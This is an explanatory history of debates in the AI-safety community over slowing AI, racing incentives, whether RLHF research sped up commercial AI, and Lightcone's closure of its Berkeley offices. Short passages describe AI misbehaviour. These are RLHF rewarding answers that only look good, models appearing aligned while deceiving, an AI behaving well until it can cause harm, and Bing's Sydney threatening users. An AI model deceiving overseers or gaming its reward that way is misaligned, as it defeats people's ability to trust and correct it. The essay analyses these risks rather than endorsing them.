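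AI Impacts then examined three cases in more depth. The first is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, which *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates could stop global warming for $1–10 billion a year, with benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Most climate scientists oppose the research, and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments, so nobody knows whether the method is safe enough to use. In the second case, nuclear power, American safety oversight has made plants about ten times as expensive to build, according to *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts' summary of the findings. The third is challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethical objections kept companies from running them in time.

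These sums would tempt anyone who could collect them, but collecting them is difficult, and AI Impacts regarded this as the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. A cooler planet benefits everyone, but no company can charge everyone for it, whereas a company that trains a better AI model can sell it immediately. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* made a similar point about nuclear power, estimating that a developer can train and release an AI system within a year and break even a few years later.

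AI Impacts saw other differences. Inspectors can recognise a half-built reactor, but a data centre training a dangerous AI looks much like one updating a search engine. Norms against geoengineering formed while the field was tiny, but thousands of people had already built careers on AI. Partial success might also be worthless, because a single AI system might be enough to endanger everyone, whereas half as many nuclear plants produce roughly half as much waste.

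Some readers would see the list as an argument against Grace. The strep vaccine ban looks like a terrible mistake, and AI Impacts called public support for the current nuclear safety rules gravely mistaken. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Matthew Barnett wrote that society tends to regulate technology too heavily and that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to be different, so more advocacy would probably make overregulation worse. Grace claimed only that restraint is possible, and even excessive restraint supports that claim, though a record with so many errors is an odd source of hope.

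One of Grace's examples, the restraint on nuclear power, has since become less secure as a model for restraining AI. Demand for AI is now weakening that restraint, as companies try to build and restart nuclear plants to power nearby data centres.

### Would racing pay?

People often told Grace that if the United States or the careful companies slowed down, China or Facebook would win. She replied that they were assuming a particular game, and set out three versions of it with invented payoffs. In each, two players decide whether to build AI, and building uses up 1 unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10. In what Grace called the suicide race, if anyone builds, both players lose everything. In the third version, building has a 50% chance of making both players lose everything and otherwise leads to the ordinary arms race, so each payoff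 is the average of those in the other two games.

| Choices | Arms race | Suicide race | Even chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only you build | 9, −10 | −11, −10 | −1, −10 |
| Only the other side builds | −10, 9 | −10, −11 | −10, −1 |
| Both build | −1, −1 | −11, −11 | −6, −6 |

In each pair of numbers, your payoff comes first. In the arms race, you should build whether or not the other side does, since 9 beats 0 and −1 beats −10. In the suicide race, you should never build. Grace (2023) made the same point without numbers in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, arguing that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

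With a 50% chance of disaster, the best choice is to copy the other player. If they build, you get −6 by building and −10 by holding back. If they hold back, you get 0 by holding back too and −1 by building.

Grace noted that a lower or higher risk would turn this game into one of the others, and the thresholds follow from her payoffs. Let *p* be the chance of disaster. If the other side holds back, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is above zero only when *p* is below 45%. If the other side builds, building as well is worth −1 − 10*p*, which is better than the −10 from holding back unless *p* is above 90%. So a player who is sure the rival will race should race too, unless they are nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky.

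In these payoffs, extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction were a hundred times worse, the 45% threshold would fall to about 0.9%, and almost nobody who took the risk seriously should start a race. The 90% threshold wouldn't change, because in this game the second builder adds nothing to the danger. So the toy game gives a strong reason not to go first but very little reason to stay out once a rival has started.

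Grace therefore built a richer model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and one side's safety work partly helps the other. Her example seems to favour racing. An AI that nobody has aligned has only a 7% chance of killing everyone and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Your rival puts all its effort into capabilities. If you do the same, you have an even chance of winning. If you put all your effort into safety, you are certain to lose, but half of your safety work benefits the rival. You also trust the rival's judgement slightly less than your own, and expect it to spoil the future 5% of the time even with an aligned AI.

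Suppose the best future is worth 100 and extinction 0, and a mediocre lock-in is worth 5 or −5. Suppose too that half of full safety means an even chance of an aligned AI, and that an unaligned AI which causes neither disaster turns out well. Then:

- Your victory without safety is worth 0.86 × 100 + 0.07 × 5 ≈ 86.4.
- The rival's victory without safety is worth very slightly less, about 86.3.
- The rival's victory with an aligned AI is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 5 ≈ 94.8.

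If you race, somebody wins without safety, and the result is worth about 86.3 on average. If you work only on safety, the rival wins, but its AI is aligned half the time, and the average is about 90.5. Racing is the worse choice even though the other side races and the risk of doom is only 7%.

The result depends on how much you trust the rival. In this example, racing becomes the better choice for anyone who expects a rival with an aligned AI to achieve less than about 86% of what is possible, and many people would expect less than that from an authoritarian government. The gain also disappears if the rival ignores your safety research. Grace knew both objections and reproduced them from conversations with friends. She called her models flawed, and claimed only that whether to race was far less obvious than people thought.

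The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, has since developed her argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He compares AI to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, so each wants to join in if the other will. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes ahead, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither does. You might rush if you were sure the competitor would, but if it is holding back, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage points. He adds that a country that assumes its rival will rush ahead can bring about the race it fears.

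Carlsmith also gives the best reply, which is that a player who doesn't believe in the danger will rush whatever the other does, and won't want an agreement either. In that respect the real situation could be worse than an arms race. Grace had compared refraining from dangerous AI to not eating sand, which needs no treaty because almost nobody wants to eat it. But the comparison only holds if people know the AI is dangerous.

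By 2026 Grace was still explaining that a lot of people racing doesn't show that racing is good for them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, she imagines several cities rushing to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Meanwhile, people in the industry had been promoting the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Donald Trump's inauguration to tell him that America must win "the AI War". This promotion weakens Grace's hope that good information would be enough, because some of the people best placed to inform governments profit from the race, but it doesn't affect her claim about incentives.

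### What a delay would buy

Yudkowsky's circle tended to assume that even a huge effort to slow AI would delay it by only a couple of years. Grace thought even that delay would be worthwhile, since safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change in weeks, as it did in February 2020. She also doubted the estimate, because regulation and public distaste often hold a technology back for much longer.

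Critics questioned whether slowing AI early would help much. One wanted to save any slowdown for later, as in the case Alexander reconstructed for OpenAI, and guessed that a year of safety research with advanced AI systems might achieve as much as ten years without them. Another noted that the field had already had something like a pause. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, alignment researchers had no general AI system to experiment on and spent the time on theory that mostly led nowhere, including MIRI's. This objection is hard for Grace to answer, although it applies less to a delay that begins now, when researchers have powerful systems to work with.

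Another objection, known as the overhang argument, is that chips and methods would keep improving during a pause, so AI might leap forward when it ended. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* answers that this treats the rebound, a secondary effect, as larger than the delay itself. A pause would do net harm only if the rebound were so fast that researchers ended up further behind on alignment than if nobody had paused.

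Delay also means more deaths if safe AI would cure disease and ageing. Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that, for people alive today, slowing down for more than a few years probably isn't worth it. Carlsmith notes that about 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of some other catastrophe that would end civilisation's prospects. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both, he calculates, a delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this is easy to achieve for a few years but perhaps not for decades. He worries more that enforcing a worldwide slowdown would concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage, a risk that Grace hardly discussed.

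### Why people were reluctant

Grace suspected that many of the reasons people gave her weren't their real reasons. She thought some loved technology and found it painful to side with the Luddites, while some hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from old age. Others found the creation of a mind out of mathematics so interesting that they couldn't feel it was wrong. She cited a tweet by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who called the achievement "beyond good and bad". To the technology lovers, she replied that nobody has to like every technology, and that refusing a machine likely to destroy the world is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. The LessWrong reviewer thought her essay handled this point pretty well but remained hesitant, because technology has done so much for humanity that stopping any particular kind should require very strong evidence.

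Friendship also discouraged campaigning to slow AI, which many safety advocates felt would be "defecting" against their friends at the laboratories. Grace objected to the word. She argued that many AI researchers were worried about extinction themselves, and that none of them had a moral right to endanger the world. In her view, advocates who feared that the laboratories would punish them should say so, and not describe their silence as cooperation. This answers the moral objection but not the practical one, since advocates could still lose their access and influence. Grace herself said she would "pay a lot to be in the room", though she doubted that the values of whoever switched on a dangerous AI would matter much.

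Grace didn't list the fear of looking like a crank as a separate motive, but it is plain in a remark she quoted from the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes. He predicted that a campaign for regulation would fail, because everybody likes new jobs and cures for disease, and that AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Her list of restrained technologies is an answer to his first prediction. The fear of being seen as a crank was reasonable in 2022, when slowing AI had few respectable supporters, but it became less reasonable as more of them spoke up.

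Grace was also irritated by the word "we". People would explain that "we" couldn't slow down because China would win, or because it would upset "our" friends at the laboratories, as if they were steering the United States or the whole safety movement. If that group had no good move, they concluded that nobody did. Grace argued that, by their own reasoning, if America would gladly slow down and only China prevented it, China was in an excellent position to propose a mutual slowdown, and somebody could tell the Chinese so. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred had replied. Getting replies is much easier than changing a government's policy, though, and she admitted that Americans probably do have more influence at home.

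Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in AI safety, traced the reluctance to slow AI to the community's founders. Before they worked on alignment, Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and Yudkowsky the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. Ellen described both as techno-utopian. Ellen argued that they brought with them the assumptions that technological progress is inevitable, that more advanced technology is better, and that people can control it. According to Ellen, people who already shared these assumptions were the most likely to join the community, and their beliefs grew stronger after they did. Believing that AGI was inevitable gave them an excuse to spend their careers on the enjoyable technical puzzle of making it safe. Ellen thought the people building AGI used the same excuse.

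The explanation fits MIRI's early plan to build the first safe AI itself, and it accounts for the double standard that Grace complained about. But it is hard to test, because people who love technology might also reject a slowdown for good reasons. The founders also held the assumptions less firmly than Ellen implies. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the argument that cutting research funds is futile because somebody will develop the technology anyway, and Grace read him as rejecting that argument. Bostrom and Yudkowsky have since diverged, with Bostrom arguing that people alive today should want only a short delay and Yudkowsky campaigning for a halt.

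## The dispute over whether alignment research sped up commercial AI, 2022–2023

Katja Grace's list of ways to slow AI included having laboratories publish less. Some people in AI safety thought alignment researchers should also publish less, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave them a prominent example. OpenAI had turned a language model into a popular product partly by using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which alignment researchers had developed in the hope of making AI safer. In early 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led much of that work, argued over its effects with Oliver Habryka, who heads the team that runs LessWrong.

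### How RLHF works

A language model such as GPT-3 learns to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which doesn't make it good at doing what people ask. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give a hand-picked example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It produced three more writing exercises, which might well be what would come next on a web page. A version that OpenAI's alignment team had retrained with RLHF wrote the story.

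Christiano, Leike and colleagues had developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They pointed out that nobody knows how to write a formula for a well-scrambled egg, and that a rough formula may reward behaviour nobody wants. They linked this to the fear that AI systems will pursue objectives different from ours. They proposed learning the formula from people. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, asked which was better, and trained a separate network to predict the answers. About an hour of these judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

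Ouyang and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-3 in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of many prompts. From these rankings the team trained a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model to score higher.

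The scores have a definite meaning. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. In the last step the model doesn't simply maximise the score, because it might then find strange answers that score well only through the reward model's mistakes. It maximises

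score − *β* × log(new probability of the answer ÷ old probability),

where the old probability is the one from the imitation step and *β* sets how heavily the model pays for drifting away from it.

In 85% of comparisons, the contractors preferred the retrained model's answers to GPT-3's. They even preferred a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Retraining the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for OpenAI's customers, spending on aligning existing models currently did more good than spending on bigger ones. They meant this as good news for alignment, but the result would also have interested anyone trying to sell a language model.

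### Habryka's charge

In October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Habryka wrote down a long list of worries that he later published in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a post about his team's decision to close a shared workspace in Berkeley. He thought that in most possible futures RLHF made the world a good deal less safe. He expected it to lead to new products, which would bring money into AI research. It would also make unaligned systems look aligned while they were still fairly weak, so that people would take the problem less seriously, and it would give more capable systems a strong incentive to deceive. In January 2023 he added a guess that RLHF research had been "pushing on a commercialization bottleneck" and had led to a huge increase in investment and potentially an arms race between Microsoft and Google.

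OpenAI's own tests give some support to the worry about appearances. When the researchers told the retrained model to be respectful, it wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3, but when they asked for toxic text, its passages were much more toxic than GPT-3's. The training had mostly taught it to follow instructions, which a user who never asked for toxic text could easily mistake for good character. The reward creates the incentive to deceive, because the model earns a high score for whatever the raters like, including bad answers that look good.

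### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, posted on 25 January, Christiano (2023) said he still stood behind his reasons for working on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was for people, perhaps helped by other AI systems, to judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it towards the actions they judged best. He never expected the basic version to be enough, because consequences are hard to judge and an AI might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct.

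Christiano hoped to fix this with more elaborate schemes, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. All of these schemes depend on learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that was impractical for mundane reasons, so they took no interest in the deeper difficulties. RLHF was meant to answer their objection, so that researchers could build the basic system, see how it failed and work on the next problem. Christiano also wanted alignment researchers to get practice at making ideas work. He complained that Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated, including some not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters.

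As for the harm, he wrote that "RLHF is just not that important to the bottom line right now." He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that somebody else would develop it. In a footnote added long afterwards, partly in reply to Habryka, he said he would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, though not the top 10. He estimated that this work had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI nearer by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

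He thought it unwise in any case to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. He also doubted that RLHF, by covering up the symptoms, would stop people from finding deeper solutions, because he expected companies without it to cover up the same symptoms with cruder tricks.

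### Ten billion dollars

Habryka answered in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he was very confused, since ChatGPT had just succeeded and RLHF was, as he saw it, about the only thing that distinguished it from GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of it to RLHF. Christiano found this unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT had caused a stir because it was easy to use and talked directly to ordinary people, and because they hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared. He also objected that many other things had affected investment, from Google's decisions to the existence of OpenAI, and that giving each of them as much credit would explain far more variation than there was.

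Habryka guessed that the world would invest $200–500 billion in AI in 2023, that this could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on how well products did. By that estimate, $50–125 billion depended on products. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that, which seemed about right to him for by far the biggest AI product in years.

Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was counting so broadly. He was probably happy to accept an effect of $10 billion, which is 2–5% of $200–500 billion. He also withdrew part of his earlier objection, because independent effects don't simply add up, so there was room for many of the size Habryka had in mind. A hundred independent influences worth $10 billion each, some raising the total and some lowering it, typically move it by √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, rather than by $1 trillion.

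Christiano and Habryka came close to agreeing about the money but still disagreed about time. Christiano guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed 8–16 weeks, because he expected this money to be aimed at AGI much more directly than most AI investment and saw some chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously. He had credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so by his figures RLHF accounted for at least four to eight of those weeks. Neither had data for converting dollars into weeks. Habryka was also less worried about the weeks than about Microsoft and Google, which he considered less careful than the existing AGI laboratories and hard to regulate once they had committed.

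After Reuters reported that ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, he wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he had raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

### Would something else have done as well?

Habryka thought the main point of disagreement was probably whether OpenAI could have made an equally good chatbot without RLHF. Christiano believed that training a model to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred the RLHF model about 73% of the time over one trained only by imitation. That is a clear preference, but the tests didn't measure sales, and a slightly worse chatbot might have sold nearly as well.

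Users could also compare two later OpenAI models. According to one commenter, text-davinci-002 had learned to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, while text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, had gone through RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Someone who had worked with these models most days for a year agreed and had noticed a much bigger jump from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002. But another user had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT better from the first day. The jump from GPT-3 is also hard to interpret because text-davinci-002 was built on a newer underlying model.

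There is a further problem with treating text-davinci-002 as the world without RLHF. Its training also depended on people's ratings of its answers, so the substitute had borrowed from the same idea. (One commenter counted it as a kind of reinforcement learning.)

In February 2023 Habryka thought he had found a better test. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had been insulting and threatening its users, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, RLHF was the difference between a product that could make money and one that couldn't. Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it kept repeating itself, which even earlier models without RLHF didn't do. Habryka conceded that poor data might plausibly explain Sydney's behavior, but offered to bet that it would keep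 failing much worse than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it without RLHF. The test couldn't settle much, because it rested on a guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. It did suggest that RLHF might matter to a company less for improving the average answer than for preventing the occasional appalling one.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about whether someone else would soon have developed RLHF. The 2017 paper cites experiments with human feedback going back to 2009, so the idea was already public. Christiano also pointed to John Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning and whose team, he believed, had built ChatGPT. He thought Schulman would obviously have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka wasn't persuaded, because Schulman cared about safety and might have held back if Christiano had argued forcefully that RLHF would help to commercialise AI. Habryka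 wanted an example from a laboratory outside Christiano's influence, and didn't think Anthropic counted, since so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

This dispute reflected a more general disagreement, which the history of one chatbot could not settle. Christiano tends to think that technologies arrive when the conditions are right, while Habryka tends to think that a good deal depends on what particular people do.

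### What the early start was worth

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano rejected both claims, replying that doing something sooner matters even if it is bound to happen, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

This is right, but it limits his defence. If RLHF was coming anyway, Christiano can claim credit for the safety knowledge only for the years by which he brought it forward, just as he accepts blame for the acceleration only for those years. He answered that he and his colleagues had worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, so for a while the field would get the knowledge without much acceleration.

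But Christiano also admitted that most of the follow-up work had gone badly. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but was off by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on something that worked with smaller models. He called this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work, and it seems better than Habryka's $10 billion argument because it doesn't depend on a guess about investment. Christiano also thought that if safety-minded people had done harm, the main argument concerned their part in training language models at all, not RLHF.

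Habryka and Christiano disagreed most about how large the effect was and how easily OpenAI could have found a substitute. They said much less to each other about whether the safety knowledge was worth having, or about Habryka's older worry that RLHF makes unaligned systems look safe.

### The cost of holding back

Later in 2023 a LessWrong post, *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, made the opposite complaint, that alignment researchers were becoming paralysed by the fear of speeding up AI. It criticised what it called individual withdrawal, in which worried people refuse jobs at AI companies, avoid promising lines of research, or keep their results to themselves, as MIRI had done since 2018. The writer had no general objection to a slowdown imposed by governments or agreed between companies.

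The writer argued that individuals can't stop AI by withdrawing from the field, because everyone who isn't worried carries on. Withdrawing slows AI only a little and has serious drawbacks. Fewer people at the leading companies would care about the danger, and those companies would hire fewer alignment researchers. Researchers who didn't share their work would also do worse work, and the people building the most powerful systems would never see it. The writer worried most about credibility. Politicians listen to eminent AI researchers, so if everyone who fears AI leaves the field, the remaining experts will one day tell governments that there is nothing to fear.

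One commenter answered that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists to warn about AI, were believed partly because they didn't work for a leading AI company. The writer replied that both owed their standing to years of published AI research, the kind of work the movement was now telling young people not to do. The commenter didn't think there was time for a new generation of professors to build the same standing, which would take decades.

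Steven Byrnes disliked the post's mocking tone but restated its points and accepted that all the downsides were real. He disagreed with the writer's conclusion in the comments that most people would do better to stop thinking about timelines. Byrnes argued that some actions help safety a lot while barely bringing AGI nearer, that others bring it much nearer for almost no benefit, and that people who ignore timelines can't tell which is which. He wanted people to judge case by case and keep checking. For example, he thought someone who joins OpenAI to argue for safety should ask after a while what they are really working on, whether they have argued for anything, and whether their colleagues are changing their mind in ways they wouldn't endorse.

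Byrnes did think silence was clearly right when an idea would matter a great deal if true and people were bound to discover it on the way to AGI. A researcher with such an idea would lose little by waiting until somebody else published it and discussing its consequences for safety then. Byrnes said he often reasoned this way about his own work. He found these decisions "super annoying and stressful" and never knew whether he had made them correctly, but he preferred deciding case by case to any blanket policy.

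By Christiano's account, RLHF was roughly this kind of idea, since he thought others were certain to develop it. Under Byrnes's rule, then, it seems he should have waited. He didn't because he wanted other researchers to start on the harder problems early, which they couldn't do if he kept the method to himself. A reader of the 2023 post thought all this worry was misplaced, because the net contribution of safety researchers to AI capabilities "effectively rounds to zero". Habryka, by contrast, had estimated in his October 2022 list that people worried about AGI had been responsible for a very substantial fraction of the progress towards it.

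## Why the Lightcone team closed its Berkeley offices, 2023

On 26 January 2023, the day after Christiano posted his defence of RLHF, Habryka's team told the people who used its shared offices in Berkeley that it would close them by the end of March. MIRI had wound down a research programme because it had failed, but Habryka's team was closing offices that people used and that funders would probably have kept paying for. Habryka's main reason was that he no longer knew whether the offices did more good than harm.

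### Somewhere to work

Habryka recalls in *Lightcone Infrastructure* that LessWrong was basically dead by 2016. The following year he set out to rewrite its software from scratch. The team he recruited later took the name Lightcone Infrastructure because it had begun to do much more than run a website.

In *Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka Transcript* (2023), Habryka explained to the podcaster Daniel Filan, who used the offices for free, why the team had started providing office space. When Habryka asked alignment researchers how to improve LessWrong, more and more of them said they needed collaborators and somewhere to work. Many were working alone at home on a problem they thought might decide humanity's future, and he guessed that 60–70% of them became seriously depressed or anxious. The pandemic had also convinced him that the community should be able to act together in person.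 He expected several years at least as crazy as 2020 before AGI arrived.

The offices opened in August 2021 in space rented from WeWork, and 500–600 people used them in all. Katja Grace's AI Impacts had its main office there, as did two other organisations. According to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, the team spent about $70,000 a month on rent, $35,000 on food and drink and $5,000 on contractors. Staff time added $75,000 a year, bringing the total to roughly $1.4 million a year. The team said cost had little to do with the decision to close, and expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept paying.

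### The list of October 2022

Habryka had these doubts before FTX collapsed. In the October 2022 list that contained his objection to RLHF, he wrote that one of the main effects of talking about alignment had been to get more people "really hyped about AGI" and interested in racing towards it. As far as he could see, learning about the danger hadn't made people hesitate.

He considered two explanations for why people worried about AGI had contributed so much to progress towards it. Thinking about AGI all day might make a person better at building it, or the community might attract intelligent people open to weird ideas, who would do well in AI research anyway. He thought the second explanation somewhat less likely, but if it is right, some of these people might have made the same progress without hearing the warnings.

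Much alignment research looked to him like capabilities research. He suspected that researchers liked to claim both labels because this earned them more credit, especially from effective altruists. He also thought that many of them were mainly trying to make alignment seem like a legitimate field rather than to solve the problem.

Habryka wanted the community to try to delay AI, even if that meant conflict with the companies, but he found that people struggled even to consider such plans. Several influential people had recently asked him to delete LessWrong posts and comments, or to threaten their authors, over subjects including OpenAI's apparent lack of seriousness about alignment. None of them had posted a rebuttal. Grace had suspected that people had unstated reasons for not opposing the laboratories, and these requests suggest that some of them were protecting reputations.

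He thought his own work might also have done harm. Making LessWrong look respectable might have narrowed what people felt able to discuss there. He feared the offices had entrenched a social hierarchy. He had also given in to strong pressure to keep out interesting but slightly awkward people, which he now thought was probably a terrible mistake.

He then questioned his own motives. His community was becoming more professional and losing things he had liked about it, and he knew that people in this position often invent "fancy rationalizations for why they like the way things used to be". He also felt threatened by the growing expectation that anyone working on alignment should be a machine learning expert. These admissions weaken his complaints about the community's culture, which are largely matters of taste. They matter less to his claim that people worried about AI helped build the AGI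 companies, because others can check that against the record.

### After FTX

FTX collapsed the next month. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had been one of Lightcone's largest funders, and Lightcone eventually returned about half of what it had received. In his messages of January 2023, Habryka called FTX the obvious example of how building up the community could do harm. But he didn't consider it much of an outlier, because he thought much of the movement was similarly loose with honesty and similarly used good ends to justify aggressive plans. He told Filan that he had seen colleagues deceive people when he worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and that the organisation had been surprisingly apathetic about it. Filan doubted that FTX was really an effective altruist organisation, since its main business was letting people trade cryptocurrency. Habryka answered that it had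 also run the Future Fund and done a lot of political advocacy.

The fraud made him more worried about Anthropic. He described the company's plan as having well-intentioned people do a lot of capabilities research so that they would have influence when AI became dangerous, and then behave more carefully than everyone else. He thought such a plan could work, but it required trust in Anthropic's leaders, and he felt only slightly better able to judge their character than that of FTX's leaders. Without that trust, he saw Anthropic as just another competitor in an arms race.

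FTX had shown that the community was bad at judging people it liked. That is a reason to distrust any plan that depends on such judgements, and not a criticism of Anthropic's leaders in particular. Alexander drew much the same lesson about Sam Altman a few weeks later.

In the most widely quoted passage of the messages, Habryka wrote that alignment ideas, effective altruism and the rationality community had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would have felt better about a world without the three companies, though he was quite uncertain. He also thought the community had substantially changed how soon AGI would arrive.

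His reasoning about the offices followed from this. He had thought of Lightcone as pouring fuel into an engine that was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. Suppose the offices increased everything the community did by a fraction *f*, and that all this work together was worth *V*. The offices were then worth

*f* × *V*.

If *V* is negative, the offices did harm, and running them better increased that harm. Habryka thought a negative *V* was likely enough that he couldn't justify the effort and money, though he didn't claim to know it was negative. He thought he might well return to the work with new conviction.

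One commenter objected that the offices must have helped some kinds of work more than others. In an invented example, safety research is worth +10 and work that ends up helping AI companies is worth −12, so the community as a whole does harm. If the offices increase the first by 10% and the second by 5%, they contribute 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 and are worth keeping. Habryka's argument therefore also has to assume that he couldn't choose whom to help. He said that Lightcone's projects "pretty indiscriminately" accelerated whatever was around them, and his colleague Ben Pace's account of how they invited people supports this.

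### Pace's reasons

Pace, who announced the closure, had reasons of his own, some of them practical. The team was working at two sites, and he thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week at the offices to understand how they were doing. An office is also hard to experiment with, because people come to rely on it. He had hoped that the users would inspire each other to do great things, but most didn't seem to put their hearts into the place. He looked for songs, stories and in-jokes as signs that they had, and decided early on that these wouldn't appear.

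He had also lost faith in the people he was inviting. He and his colleagues had chosen them partly for work the team respected and partly for their good standing in the movement, judged by things like funding and readership. Over the past year standing had come to dominate his choices, but he no longer thought it showed that someone cared about ethics or had done great work. One newcomer spoke of looking for the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano. When he asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they had in mind, the newcomer admitted that they didn't know much about Yudkowsky and were repeating something a colleague often said.

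Pace thought FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the main projects that had gained from the movement's resources without being true to its principles. The organisations he thought were true to them, such as MIRI, had closed or lost support. He was irritated that people kept framing alignment as a debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had far more money and staff than either, and had barely explained his views.

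In the comments, Pace said he had wanted to move on mainly because he thought the team could do something greater. For most of the time, he had still considered the offices worth running. Before they closed, he interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other users, and became more hopeful after hearing of good effects he hadn't known about. So the fear of doing harm was mainly Habryka's reason, and the closure might have happened without it, though perhaps later.

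### How could an office do that?

The commenter who had questioned whether the offices helped everything equally also asked for evidence of the community's role in the AI labs. They readily accepted that it had helped found Anthropic. For OpenAI, they remembered hearing only that important people had talked at effective altruist events, which is far from showing that OpenAI wouldn't otherwise exist. For DeepMind, they recalled that Yudkowsky had accidentally persuaded one of the founders to work on AGI, and asked whether there was anything else.

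The evidence is stronger for Anthropic and DeepMind than for OpenAI. The movement largely funded Anthropic at the start, and Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, but OpenAI's founders already wanted to beat Google. Habryka makes the claim about all three companies together in his messages.

The commenter also asked what any of this had to do with the offices, where, as far as they could tell, most people thought bringing AGI nearer was bad. All three companies existed before the offices opened, so the offices can't have helped to found them. Pace replied with a story about the future in which a clever, charismatic person with horrible ethics gets into the offices by being in good standing, recruits talented people who expect to do good, and then uses them for something corrupt. The commenter thought Bankman-Fried had gained his standing through his money. Pace disagreed, pointing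 to Bankman-Fried's years in the movement and his sophisticated ethical views, and said that if the offices had existed five years earlier, the team would have let him work there.

That is a plausible way for an office to do harm, but it is about fraud and bad character and doesn't show that these offices sped up AI. The commenter also complained that the messages discussed only possible harms. A calculation that leaves out benefits will tend to come out negative.

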